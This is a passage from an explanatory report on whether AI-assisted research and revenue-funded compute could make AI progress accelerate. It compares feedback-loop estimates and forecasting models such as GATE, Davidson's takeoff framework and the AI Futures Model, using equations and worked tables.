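| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first. The table shows how much the estimate depends on judgement. Without the doubling for better capabilities, the final estimate would be about 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought also made a separate estimate of between 1 and 2, which counts only efficiency gains in running models. But that estimate leaves out the reductions in the last three rows, two for fixed compute and one for worsening returns.

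More recent estimates are similar and also uncertain. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90 percent interval extends below 1. The historical data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and call for targeted experiments instead.

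A value above 1 does not show how quickly progress would accelerate. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates and leave out limits on compute and data. They calculate that each doubling takes 24 percent less time and that progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

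Much of the speed in Forethought's simulations therefore comes from the initial speedup when full automation begins. Forethought defines this as 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, with each system thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It estimates that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would then happen in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year's worth means a year of progress at recent rates from compute and software together.

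### Applying the estimates to partial automation

Forethought's main simulations begin when AI can do all the research, and they hold compute constant. They test whether software progress alone could sustain an acceleration. They can't show whether revenue-funded compute or AI-accelerated research contributes more before full automation, because they leave out compute growth and the people who still do part of the research during that period.

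Some of the inputs do carry over. The estimates of $r$ are based on past work by human researchers, so they are evidence of how hard improvements are to find, whoever looks for them. The same goes for the weight of labour relative to compute. With Forethought's median values, doubling the number of researchers makes software progress about 23 percent faster, and doubling their thinking speed makes it about 41 percent faster. In August Greenblatt privately estimated that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7, which would speed up software progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. METR's later estimate suggests a larger effect, so either AI multiplied labour by much more than Greenblatt thought, or compute holds research back less than Forethought assumes.

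The threshold of 1 does not carry over, because it depends on labour growing in proportion to software. During partial automation, a one percent improvement in software raises total research labour by less than one percent. Call that smaller percentage σ. The condition for acceleration without more compute becomes

$$r \times \sigma > 1$$

With $r$ at 1.2, σ would have to exceed 0.83. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, AI's half of the work took 5 of the project's 55 days, so making the AI one percent faster would speed up the project by only about 0.09 percent. This calculation leaves out the new tasks a better model can take over, which could raise σ a great deal. The coding-uplift trend is an attempt to measure how quickly that happens, though only for coding. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence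 explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Forethought also expects AI systems to make many of the easier discoveries before full automation. Some of the acceleration would then happen during partial automation, leaving less for later. In a variant of its simulation that includes this period, AI assistance initially makes software progress 10 percent faster, and its effect grows over five years to the level of full automation. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 percent in this variant, although Forethought attributes the increase to the more favourable values it used for $r$ and for the distance to the limits of software.

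In this variant, however, the boost from AI assistance grows because compute grows, about 4,000-fold over the five years at a preset rate. If compute grew more slowly, the boost would arrive later. The simulation also lets better software speed up research from the start, but it uses the same formula as after full automation, when labour grows in proportion to software.

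## How the two loops strengthen each other

In Forethought's simulation of partial automation, AI helps research more each year because compute grows at a preset rate. A real company has to pay for that compute, and it can buy more if its better models sell. Economists who model the two loops together therefore argue that each loop's effect depends on the other's strength, so ranking them separately makes little sense.

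Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company hires researchers at a rate that would raise capability by 1 percent a year without feedback. A loop with a gain of 0.4 adds 0.4 percentage points to that growth, the extra growth adds a further 0.16, and so on, which brings the total to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 percent. With two such loops, the gains add up to 0.8 and the total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 percent. If either loop stopped, growth would fall from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, a loss of two thirds. Attributing to each loop the growth that would be lost without it therefore gives two shares that add up to 133 percent.

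### A model with both loops

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in three steps, starting from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In it, the rate of algorithmic improvement, $\dot{A}$, depends on research labour and the quality of existing algorithms, *A*. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is the percentage by which this rate rises when *A* rises by one percent. If it were above 1, past discoveries alone would speed up growth. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth in those industries requires ever more research.

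The next step adds AI. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise capability, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. Better algorithms now affect the rate of discovery both directly and through AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing gives the strength of the research loop as one number:

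$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} > 1$$

The denominator is the shortfall that AI has to make up. The faster good ideas become harder to find, the larger it is.

The last step adds output, *Y*, which can be a whole economy's production or a single AI company's revenue. On the second reading, a more capable model earns the company more money, and the company spends it on training compute, data (*D*), experiment compute (*E*) and inference compute (*K*), which here means the chips that run its AI researchers. The condition becomes

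$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}) \;>\; 1$$

From left to right, the three terms describe these paths:

| Term | Path around the loop |
|---|---|
| Research loop | Better algorithms → more capable AI → faster research → better algorithms |
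| Training compute and data | More capable AI → more revenue → larger training runs and more data → more capable AI |
| Research compute | Better algorithms → more capable AI → more revenue → more experiments and AI researchers → better algorithms |

The training-compute term doesn't include algorithmic progress, so a company's progress could in principle accelerate even if its algorithms stopped improving, as long as its revenue responded strongly enough to capability. The research-compute term depends on both revenue and algorithms, so it would be zero if customers paid nothing extra for better models or if better algorithms didn't make models more capable.

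The formula is based on a general theorem about feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with any number of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

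The test uses a table of elasticities that lists each input's effect on its own growth and on the growth of every other input. For growth to accelerate, the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, has to exceed 1. Suppose a one percent advance in either of two fields speeds up that field's own research by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. Neither field would accelerate by itself, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both advance by one percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1.

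Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure starts from full automation of software research, so it does not apply while people still do part of that research. The theorem covers that earlier period, and Cunningham and colleagues derive their condition from it.

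### The research loop's strength today

So far Cunningham and colleagues have put numbers only on the research loop. They combine human researchers, experiment compute and AI researchers into one quantity called research effort, *R*. The gain of the loop is then

$$\text{gain} = \text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The return to research corresponds closely to Forethought's *r*. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use threefold growth per year for both, which gives a return of 1.

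The calculation assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, so the elasticity of capability is the same for both. Ten times as much training compute raises the ECI score by about 15 points. If capability is defined so that its natural logarithm is the ECI score, the elasticity is 15/ln 10, or about 6.5.

The remaining number, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises with capability. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the value at which the gain would reach 1, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this value if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

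They then compare this with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that uplift is about 9 percent per point, which gives a gain of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. On these figures, the research loop speeds up progress but could not sustain an acceleration.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes engineering work rather than research as a whole. A research uplift of 2 over the same 16 points would give a gain of only about 0.3. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the numerator and denominator come from different models.

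Other doubts suggest the gain could be higher. With the newer estimate of tenfold yearly algorithmic progress and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the gain about 1.2, above the threshold. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the effect of each point. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

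Figures in their paper also allow a separate estimate, which is lower. The effect of capability on research effort should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers times the percentage of extra AI copies that one ECI point is worth. Older data on the trade-off between training and inference suggest that a point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies. A company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold, and 30 to 60 percent to reach even the 9 percent figure. Cunningham and colleagues believe the actual share is still low, so either the fourfold uplift is much too high or the older data understate what a point is worth for recent models.

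Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR. The gain of 0.59 is rough evidence that the research loop was probably below the threshold, and the assumptions behind it could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Putting revenue into the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues leave the two revenue terms for future work. Published figures, including a revenue figure from the AI Futures Project, allow a rough illustration, though neither group makes this calculation.

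The AI Futures Project finds that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The elasticity of revenue to capability is therefore

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C} = \frac{\ln 10}{15} \approx 0.154$$

Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a training-compute term of about 1.0, because tenfold compute brings 15 ECI points, 15 points bring tenfold revenue, and tenfold revenue buys tenfold compute. The calculation sets the effect of extra data to zero because very few estimates of data spending exist, so it may understate this term.

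The last factor in the research-compute term is the weight of compute in research. If a company minimizes its costs, it moves money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar is equally useful on either, so each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves two thirds for compute. With a return to research of 1, the term is 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 × 2/3, or about 0.67.

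$$0.59 + 1.0 + 0.67 \approx 2.25$$

The sum, 2.25, is more than twice the threshold, but it is not a precise measure of strength. The three-term formula holds only if the training-compute term is below 1, and here it equals 1. Above 1, the revenue-compute loop would sustain an acceleration without the research loop.

The research loop contributes 0.59 to the sum, so the revenue terms need to contribute only 0.41 for the sum to reach 1. That requires about a quarter of the observed revenue elasticity. Without the research loop, the revenue terms would have to contribute the whole 1, which requires 60 percent of the observed elasticity. AI assistance in research therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration possible with much weaker sales growth, even though it could not sustain one alone.

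The example also shows why the two loops are difficult to rank. The revenue-compute loop is stronger, at 1.67 to 0.59, if it includes the research-compute term, but the research loop is stronger, at 1.25 to 1.0, if the term is counted there instead. Chips that human researchers use for experiments fit better with the revenue-compute loop, because that path would exist even if AI gave researchers no help. Chips that run AI researchers fit both loops, so as companies spend more of their research budgets on them, more of the total will belong to neither loop alone.

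### Testing the revenue figures

The revenue elasticity is the least reliable number in the example, because revenue and capability have both risen over time. Revenue would have grown somewhat even if the models had stayed the same, because customers learn to use a product and tell others about it, and companies hire sales staff.

At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the observed tenfold increase in revenue per 15 points means revenue grows about 8.6-fold a year. If the true elasticity were only a quarter of the observed one, revenue would have grown about fivefold a year even with unchanged models, which seems high.

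However, one elasticity does not fit both leading companies. The table applies the frontier's 14 points a year to both, but their revenue grew at different rates. Anthropic's annualised revenue, according to You and Bye, grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's took a year to triple.

| Basis for the revenue elasticity | Elasticity | Training-compute term | Research-compute term | Sum, with the research loop at 0.59 |
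|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: tenfold per 15 points | 0.154 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.157 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, year to August 2026 | 0.080 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| A quarter of the AI Futures Project's figure | 0.038 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's figures leave much less room for growth from other causes. If its revenue would have risen 1.8-fold a year with unchanged models, the sum would be about 1. That much growth is easy to believe for a young product that people are still discovering. If the research uplift were also 2 instead of 4, the sum would be about 0.7. The evidence is compatible with both answers, and 2.25 is closer to a high estimate than a central one.

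Anthropic's faster growth may also reflect customers who moved from competitors. Any company whose models improve faster than its rivals' can gain sales this way, but the industry as a whole cannot. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecast argues that competition between similar models could hold revenue down however capable the models became. Another argues that much of the AI revenue in 2026 comes from pilot projects and deals financed by suppliers. These are only readers' comments, but both effects would weaken the link between capability and sustainable revenue.

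The effect of revenue also depends on how much compute spending grows with it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company's investment in each input grows in proportion to its output. In practice, investors supply much of the money. Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown about fourfold a year, while its revenue has grown about tenfold. If that pattern held, ten percent more revenue would bring only about six percent more compute. The revenue terms in the example would then shrink from 1.67 to about 1.0, though the total would still be 1.6.

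Cunningham and colleagues suggest that *Y* could instead stand for a company's whole budget, including what it raises from investors. The relevant elasticity would then be how much extra money a better model brings in from any source. This could be larger or smaller than the revenue elasticity. Investors who see a promising model may pay for chips long before customers do, but they may also stop paying for reasons unrelated to the models. Cunningham and colleagues have no estimate of how capability affects financing.

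Treating *Y* as one company's revenue also means assuming that the company can buy more chips without raising their price much. The recent rise in chip rents makes that assumption doubtful.

### When one loop outruns the other

The calculation uses the same ECI score to predict both research productivity and revenue, but the skills that help AI researchers differ somewhat from those most customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, because AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code.

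If that happened, the research loop could speed up without bringing in much more revenue. The company would get better algorithms but not the money for correspondingly larger experiments, and the research-compute term would be small. Conversely, a model could handle office work well and earn a great deal but produce few useful ideas about training methods. The two loops strengthen each other most when the same improvement serves both researchers and customers, and improvements in coding come closest to this so far.

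Progress within AI research can also be uneven. Amdahl's law applies here too. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", the feedback accelerates progress for a while, then weakens as the other process takes up most of the compute. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, a program that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

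An experiment at METR suggests the spurts could be short. Researchers there gave an AI agent the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model, and compared the results with what people achieve for the same money. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each further one percent of speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run on one task, but it is a reason for caution about the research-compute term, because extra revenue adds little if the AI agents it pays for soon run out of ideas.

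*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes the number of AI researchers from what they can do. It defines efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over, and capability as the share of research tasks it can perform. In simpler models, the two are interchangeable. The paper considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field.

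Revenue can pay for more copies of an AI, and better efficiency also makes more copies possible. Revenue cannot directly buy the ability to do a task that no existing model can do, but larger training runs and better algorithms can help develop it. During partial automation, money spent on training compute may therefore help the research loop more than the same money spent on running AI researchers, because a new skill also makes the existing copies more useful, though nobody has measured the difference.

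### Strength and speed

Cunningham and colleagues say they leave the revenue terms out of their calibration because the model is simpler without them and the larger economic loops will be slower. A slow loop can still be strong, but its slowness limits how much it can contribute before full automation.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in his model of the research loop. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an infection will spread:

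$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a capability improvement would raise research productivity if a company could use it fully, and χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The denominator, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes harder (σ had a different meaning in the discussion of returns to software research). If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, the numerator corresponds to $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and the denominator to $1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, so the two thresholds are closely related.

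Burtsev finds that extra spending or compute can speed up progress without bringing the system any closer to the threshold, because improvements arrive faster but the easier ones also run out faster. This finding treats the general level of research spending as set from outside the system, like a $10 billion grant that would arrive whatever the models could do. Revenue that grows because the models improve is part of the feedback and does count towards the threshold, so the finding is consistent with the idea that revenue helps to produce an acceleration.

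Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification. A company with a very large budget can advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, while a company whose number has just risen above 1 may look no different from before. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each new model improves the productivity of the next development cycle and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

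Feedback can speed up progress even if the reproduction number never reaches the threshold of 1. In one such scenario from Burtsev, AI assistance shortens the time to a level of capability he labels artificial general intelligence by 2.7 years, from 24 years to a little over 21. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the scenario supports the general point but not the dates.

The delay limits the speed once the reproduction number is above 1. With very fast research, a small extra improvement grows at a rate of at most

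$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

where τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as higher research productivity. Burtsev applies this to research, with a delay of six months in his main scenarios. Applying it to revenue as well gives a rough comparison. Take the revenue terms from the example, with a combined strength of 1.67 and a delay of eighteen months. An extra improvement would double in about 24 months. A research loop with a gain of 1.2 and a delay of six months would take about 23 months, so despite its smaller gain it would be just as fast.

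With a gain of 0.59, however, the shorter delay would make the effect of each improvement fade sooner, without producing an acceleration. Based on the evidence for 2026, the research loop gives a quicker boost, but the revenue-compute loop may be stronger over several years.

Feedback can also pass between companies. Burtsev's model includes networks of laboratories that learn from one another, and a network can exceed the threshold even when none of its laboratories does so alone. In one scenario, three laboratories with strong exchange and 20 percent less research effort than the reference case cover the later stretch of progress in 2.8 years. Competing blocs with 20 percent more effort and weaker exchange take 4.4 years, although they reach the start of that stretch sooner. These settings are also illustrative, but they suggest that a company's revenue can strengthen its competitors' research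 loops if the competitors copy the methods it pays to discover.

### Shares of today's growth

The other way to compare the loops is by their shares of current growth in effective compute. At a research uplift of 1.2, the research loop accounted for about 7 percent of that growth. By the same method, at an uplift of 1.4 it accounts for 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, of algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply 42 percent of growth in effective compute, as the older estimates suggest, the loop's share of that growth is about 12 percent.

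Higher spending on training compute accounts for 46 percent of growth. Only part of this comes from the revenue-compute loop, because spending would have grown somewhat even if the models had not improved. If better models caused half of the increase in spending, through sales or investors' expectations of sales, the loop would account for 23 percent of growth, about twice the research loop's 12 percent.

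The fraction of one-half is a guess, so the table shows how large it must be for the revenue-compute loop to have the larger effect at several values of research uplift.

| Research uplift | Research loop's share of all growth | Fraction of spending growth that better models must have caused for the revenue-compute loop to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7% | 15% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 26% |
| 2 | 21% | 46% |
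| 4 | 32% | 69% |

At an uplift of 1.4, the revenue-compute loop contributes more than the research loop if better models caused more than about a quarter of the growth in spending. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the research loop's share rises to 17 percent and the share from higher spending falls to 32 percent. That raises the threshold to just over half of the growth in spending.

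This comparison counts only training compute. Revenue also pays for some of the experiment compute that helps researchers improve algorithms. At an uplift of 1.4, AI assistance accounts for 12 of the 42 points that come from algorithms, and researchers and compute account for the other 30. If two thirds of research effort is compute, as in the worked example, and researchers and compute have grown at similar rates, growth in research compute accounts for about 20 of those 30 points. Training and research compute together would then supply 78 percent of growth, AI assistance 12 percent and the rising number of researchers 10 percent.

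Those figures imply a much larger role for compute than the usual 58 percent, but they depend on how well chips can substitute for researchers. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose a cheap alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

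## How forecasting models connect revenue, compute and research

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters need a number or a rule for every link between sales, chips and algorithms, so they cannot wait for someone to ask research managers these questions.

A forecasting model calculates some links from its own earlier results and takes others as inputs, such as a table of how much compute a company will own each year. An input doesn't respond to anything else in the model, so its elasticity is zero. Because a loop's gain is the product of its elasticities, a single input makes the gain zero. This is why the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues has no research loop. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues includes every link, but its revenue terms don't have numerical values yet.

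Three other models simulate how automation spreads over time. Tom Davidson published his in 2023, and Epoch AI published its model in 2025. The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He mostly assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if companies could profitably adapt their work to it within a year.

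A summary on the website of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives his best guess that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all the tasks as to do 20 percent of them. The median time for that increase in his simulation is three years. He splits training compute into computation per dollar and spending, which gives

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{algorithmic efficiency} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

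At the long-run growth rates given earlier, a 10,000-fold increase would take about three and a half years, so the three-year median implies only slightly faster growth.

The simulation in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* moves forward in small time steps. It has three production functions, which are formulas for how much output comes from given inputs, covering goods and services, chip research and software research. The inputs are equipment, human labour and effective compute, and a setting in each formula determines how easily one can replace another. The results of each step determine how much equipment and compute the next step starts with, and how many tasks AI can do. Labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

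The model determines research speed internally. When AI becomes able to do more research tasks, it takes them over, using effective compute, and people immediately move to the remaining ones. Better algorithms and chips then raise effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the research.

The rule for spending is simpler. Investment in AI grows at first much as it does now, then faster once enough important actors "wake up" to AI's economic potential. The date of this wake-up varies between simulations, but profits do not determine how fast spending grows afterwards. The simulation includes some feedback from output to compute, because a larger world economy can invest more, but it does not represent individual companies earning revenue from AI models and deciding how many chips to buy.

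Davidson has called the missing profit incentives a significant weakness. If AI companies couldn't capture enough of the value they create, they might not be able to raise money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion. Spending would then level off even though the technology kept improving.

He also chose settings that let AI speed up research more than output. He reasoned that billions of copies of the best minds, running at 100 times human speed, could greatly speed up research but could not speed up the supply of goods and services nearly as much. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed. Most of the acceleration during partial automation therefore comes from faster research on software and chips. His judgement about the physical economy is reasonable, but he built it into the model as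 an assumption, so the simulation is not evidence for it.

### How GATE handles investment

Epoch AI designed its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, so that investment responds to expected returns. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment:

$$Lc + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y$$

Here *Y* is world output and *Lc* is total consumption, the number of people times what each consumes. The planner can invest in compute ($I_Q$), chip research ($I_H$), software research ($I_S$) and other capital such as factories ($I_K$). The planner knows the future fully and chooses the combination that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. An extra data centre is worth building if the output it later makes possible is worth more than the consumption people give up now.

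As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the world's tasks, and more copies of it can work on each one. This raises output, so the planner can invest more. The loop is the same as the one between a company's revenue and compute, but with world output in place of sales. Because the planner looks ahead, it can also spend years before the resulting income arrives, much as Anthropic reserves chips for sales it has yet to make.

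Fast expansion costs extra. Let *x* be the computing capacity added over a fixed adjustment period, as a fraction of what already exists. The average price, relative to a world without bottlenecks, is

$$\frac{(1+x)^{\chi}-1}{\chi x}$$

The exponent χ measures how sharply costs rise, and the paper suggests values above 2. With χ at 3, adding as much capacity as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit. Adding twice that much costs 4.3 times the normal price, so doubling the addition multiplies the total bill by 3.7. These rising costs make GATE a closer match to the chip market of 2026 than a model with a fixed price would be. The planner also has to replace about 30 percent of the stock each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

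The equation for software research has the same shape as the ones in earlier sections, but its input is money:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I_S^{\lambda}$$

*S* is algorithmic efficiency, λ is the elasticity of progress to research spending, and φ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The equation has no terms for human or AI researchers, so a million dollars buys the same progress from a given starting point whether people or machines do the work.

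*GATE* defends this simplification by arguing that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI takes over the work. Modellers who expect people to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. But if AI researchers become ten times cheaper to run, the same budget pays for ten times as many, and the equation does not reflect this. GATE has optional extensions for investor uncertainty, for research benefits that investors cannot capture, and for workers who cannot change tasks, but none makes AI speed up research directly.

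In GATE, better algorithms can speed up research only by making the economy richer, so that it spends more on research. Once growth has settled, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research spending. If that ratio is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, efficiency can improve a hundredfold in a year only if research spending also grows a hundredfold. Using the full model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) similarly find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, is impossible in GATE.

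The investment side has the opposite problem, because it responds more strongly than real investors do. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous amount to the planner. They are not sure why real investors spend so much less, but possible reasons include doubts about the technology, expected regulation or taxes, and errors in the model that investors can see. The default settings also produce world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

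Unlike the planner in GATE, a company can't spend the benefits its customers receive. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study the general shape of the feedback and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. The model shows that expected returns could justify far more compute than current sales can pay for, but it can't be used to estimate how much more compute a developer would buy if its next model earned 10 percent more.

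### Revenue in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows one leading developer more closely than the other two models do. It takes compute from a set of input series. Halstead indirectly confirmed this in August 2026, when he listed as a weakness that nobody had updated the series since December, although he now expected more spending on data centres than he had then. Compute does not respond to revenue inside the model, so the sales growth of early 2026 did not raise the compute forecast automatically, and the forecasters have to change it by hand.

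The model calculates research speed internally, by contrast. At each level of capability, it combines people and AI agents into one quantity of coding labour, which gives the coding uplift. It also includes AI's improving research taste. Faster research then raises effective compute, which the forecasters convert into an ECI score, starting from the current score of 161 and growth rate of 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, so halving the growth rate of effective compute also halves the growth rate of the score.

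The model needs to know how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. Besides time horizons and coding uplift, the AI Futures Project now uses the revenue of the leading developer to estimate this. The forecasters treat revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. On the past trend of tenfold revenue for every 15 points, this is

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(\text{ECI}-\text{ECI}_0)/15}$$

where $R_0$ is revenue at a known score, $\text{ECI}_0$. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn when it first reached the milestone and read off the corresponding score.

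Suppose a company's annual revenue is $50 billion now and would be $500 billion at the milestone. If revenue grew tenfold a year, the company would get there in 12 months. But the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a median current rate of five- to sevenfold a year, which gives 14 to 17 months.

Revenue is therefore an indicator of capability in this model and does not pay for any chips. If the ECI rose by only 7.5 points next year, predicted revenue would grow about 3.2-fold instead of tenfold, but the compute series would stay the same. If forecasters discovered that companies earn more at each level of capability than they had thought, their forecast could change without any increase in the model's compute.

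The revenue method also leaves out other reasons why sales grow. A company can earn more from the same model by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by raising its profit margin. The forecasters try to allow for this when they choose the growth rate. Their lower figure also affects the worked example in the previous section. If five- to sevenfold revenue growth corresponds to 15 ECI points a year, the training-compute term falls from about 1.0 to between 0.70 and 0.85, and the revenue-compute loop would not be enough to sustain an acceleration without other terms.

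The AI Futures Project gives the most weight to the uplift method. The coding part of the model has three unknowns: today's uplift, the capability at which AI can do every coding task, and how the difficulty of tasks is distributed below that level. Depending on that distribution, AI might take over most tasks early and the last few much later, or nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability. In the uplift method, the forecasters supply today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the capability needed for the milestone. The recent growth of uplift is therefore one of the most important inputs, and it is known mainly from staff surveys.

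### The links compared

| | Davidson's framework | *GATE* | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | Preset growth, faster after the wake-up | Planner chooses it from world output | Input series |
| Research speed | Calculated from people, equipment, compute and AI's share of tasks | Calculated from research spending alone | Calculated from people, compute, AI coding and AI research taste |
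| Role of company revenue | None | None; world output takes its place | Indicator of capability |
| Revenue-compute loop | Partial, through the size of the economy | Complete, for the whole economy | Absent |
| Research loop | Complete, including chip research | Only through higher spending | Complete for software |
| Loop that can dominate by construction | Research loop | Revenue-compute loop | Research loop |

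If a forecaster used these models to rank the loops, the ranking would mostly reflect the modelers' choices. The AI Futures Model can still attribute much of its growth to compute, because the compute series it takes as input rises steeply. But it cannot divide that growth between compute funded by revenue from better models and compute that investors would have financed anyway.

Leaving out the effect of revenue on compute matters less in short forecasts. A company will run its models next year largely on chips it has already ordered, so a compute series based on known contracts may be more accurate than a formula that links compute to sales. Over five years, the omission could matter more. If AI-accelerated research made models much better by 2028, their sales could pay for compute that is missing from a series fixed in December 2025. The AI Futures Model would then understate growth, unless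 shortages of chips or electricity kept companies from turning the extra revenue into more compute.

### Slowing or cutting a link

Davidson's three-part product is simple enough to test by hand. As given earlier, the starting rates per year are 3.5-fold growth in training spending, a 49 percent rise in computation per dollar and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. The table shows how long the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take if one of these rates changed.

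| Change | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Spending stops growing | 6.2 |
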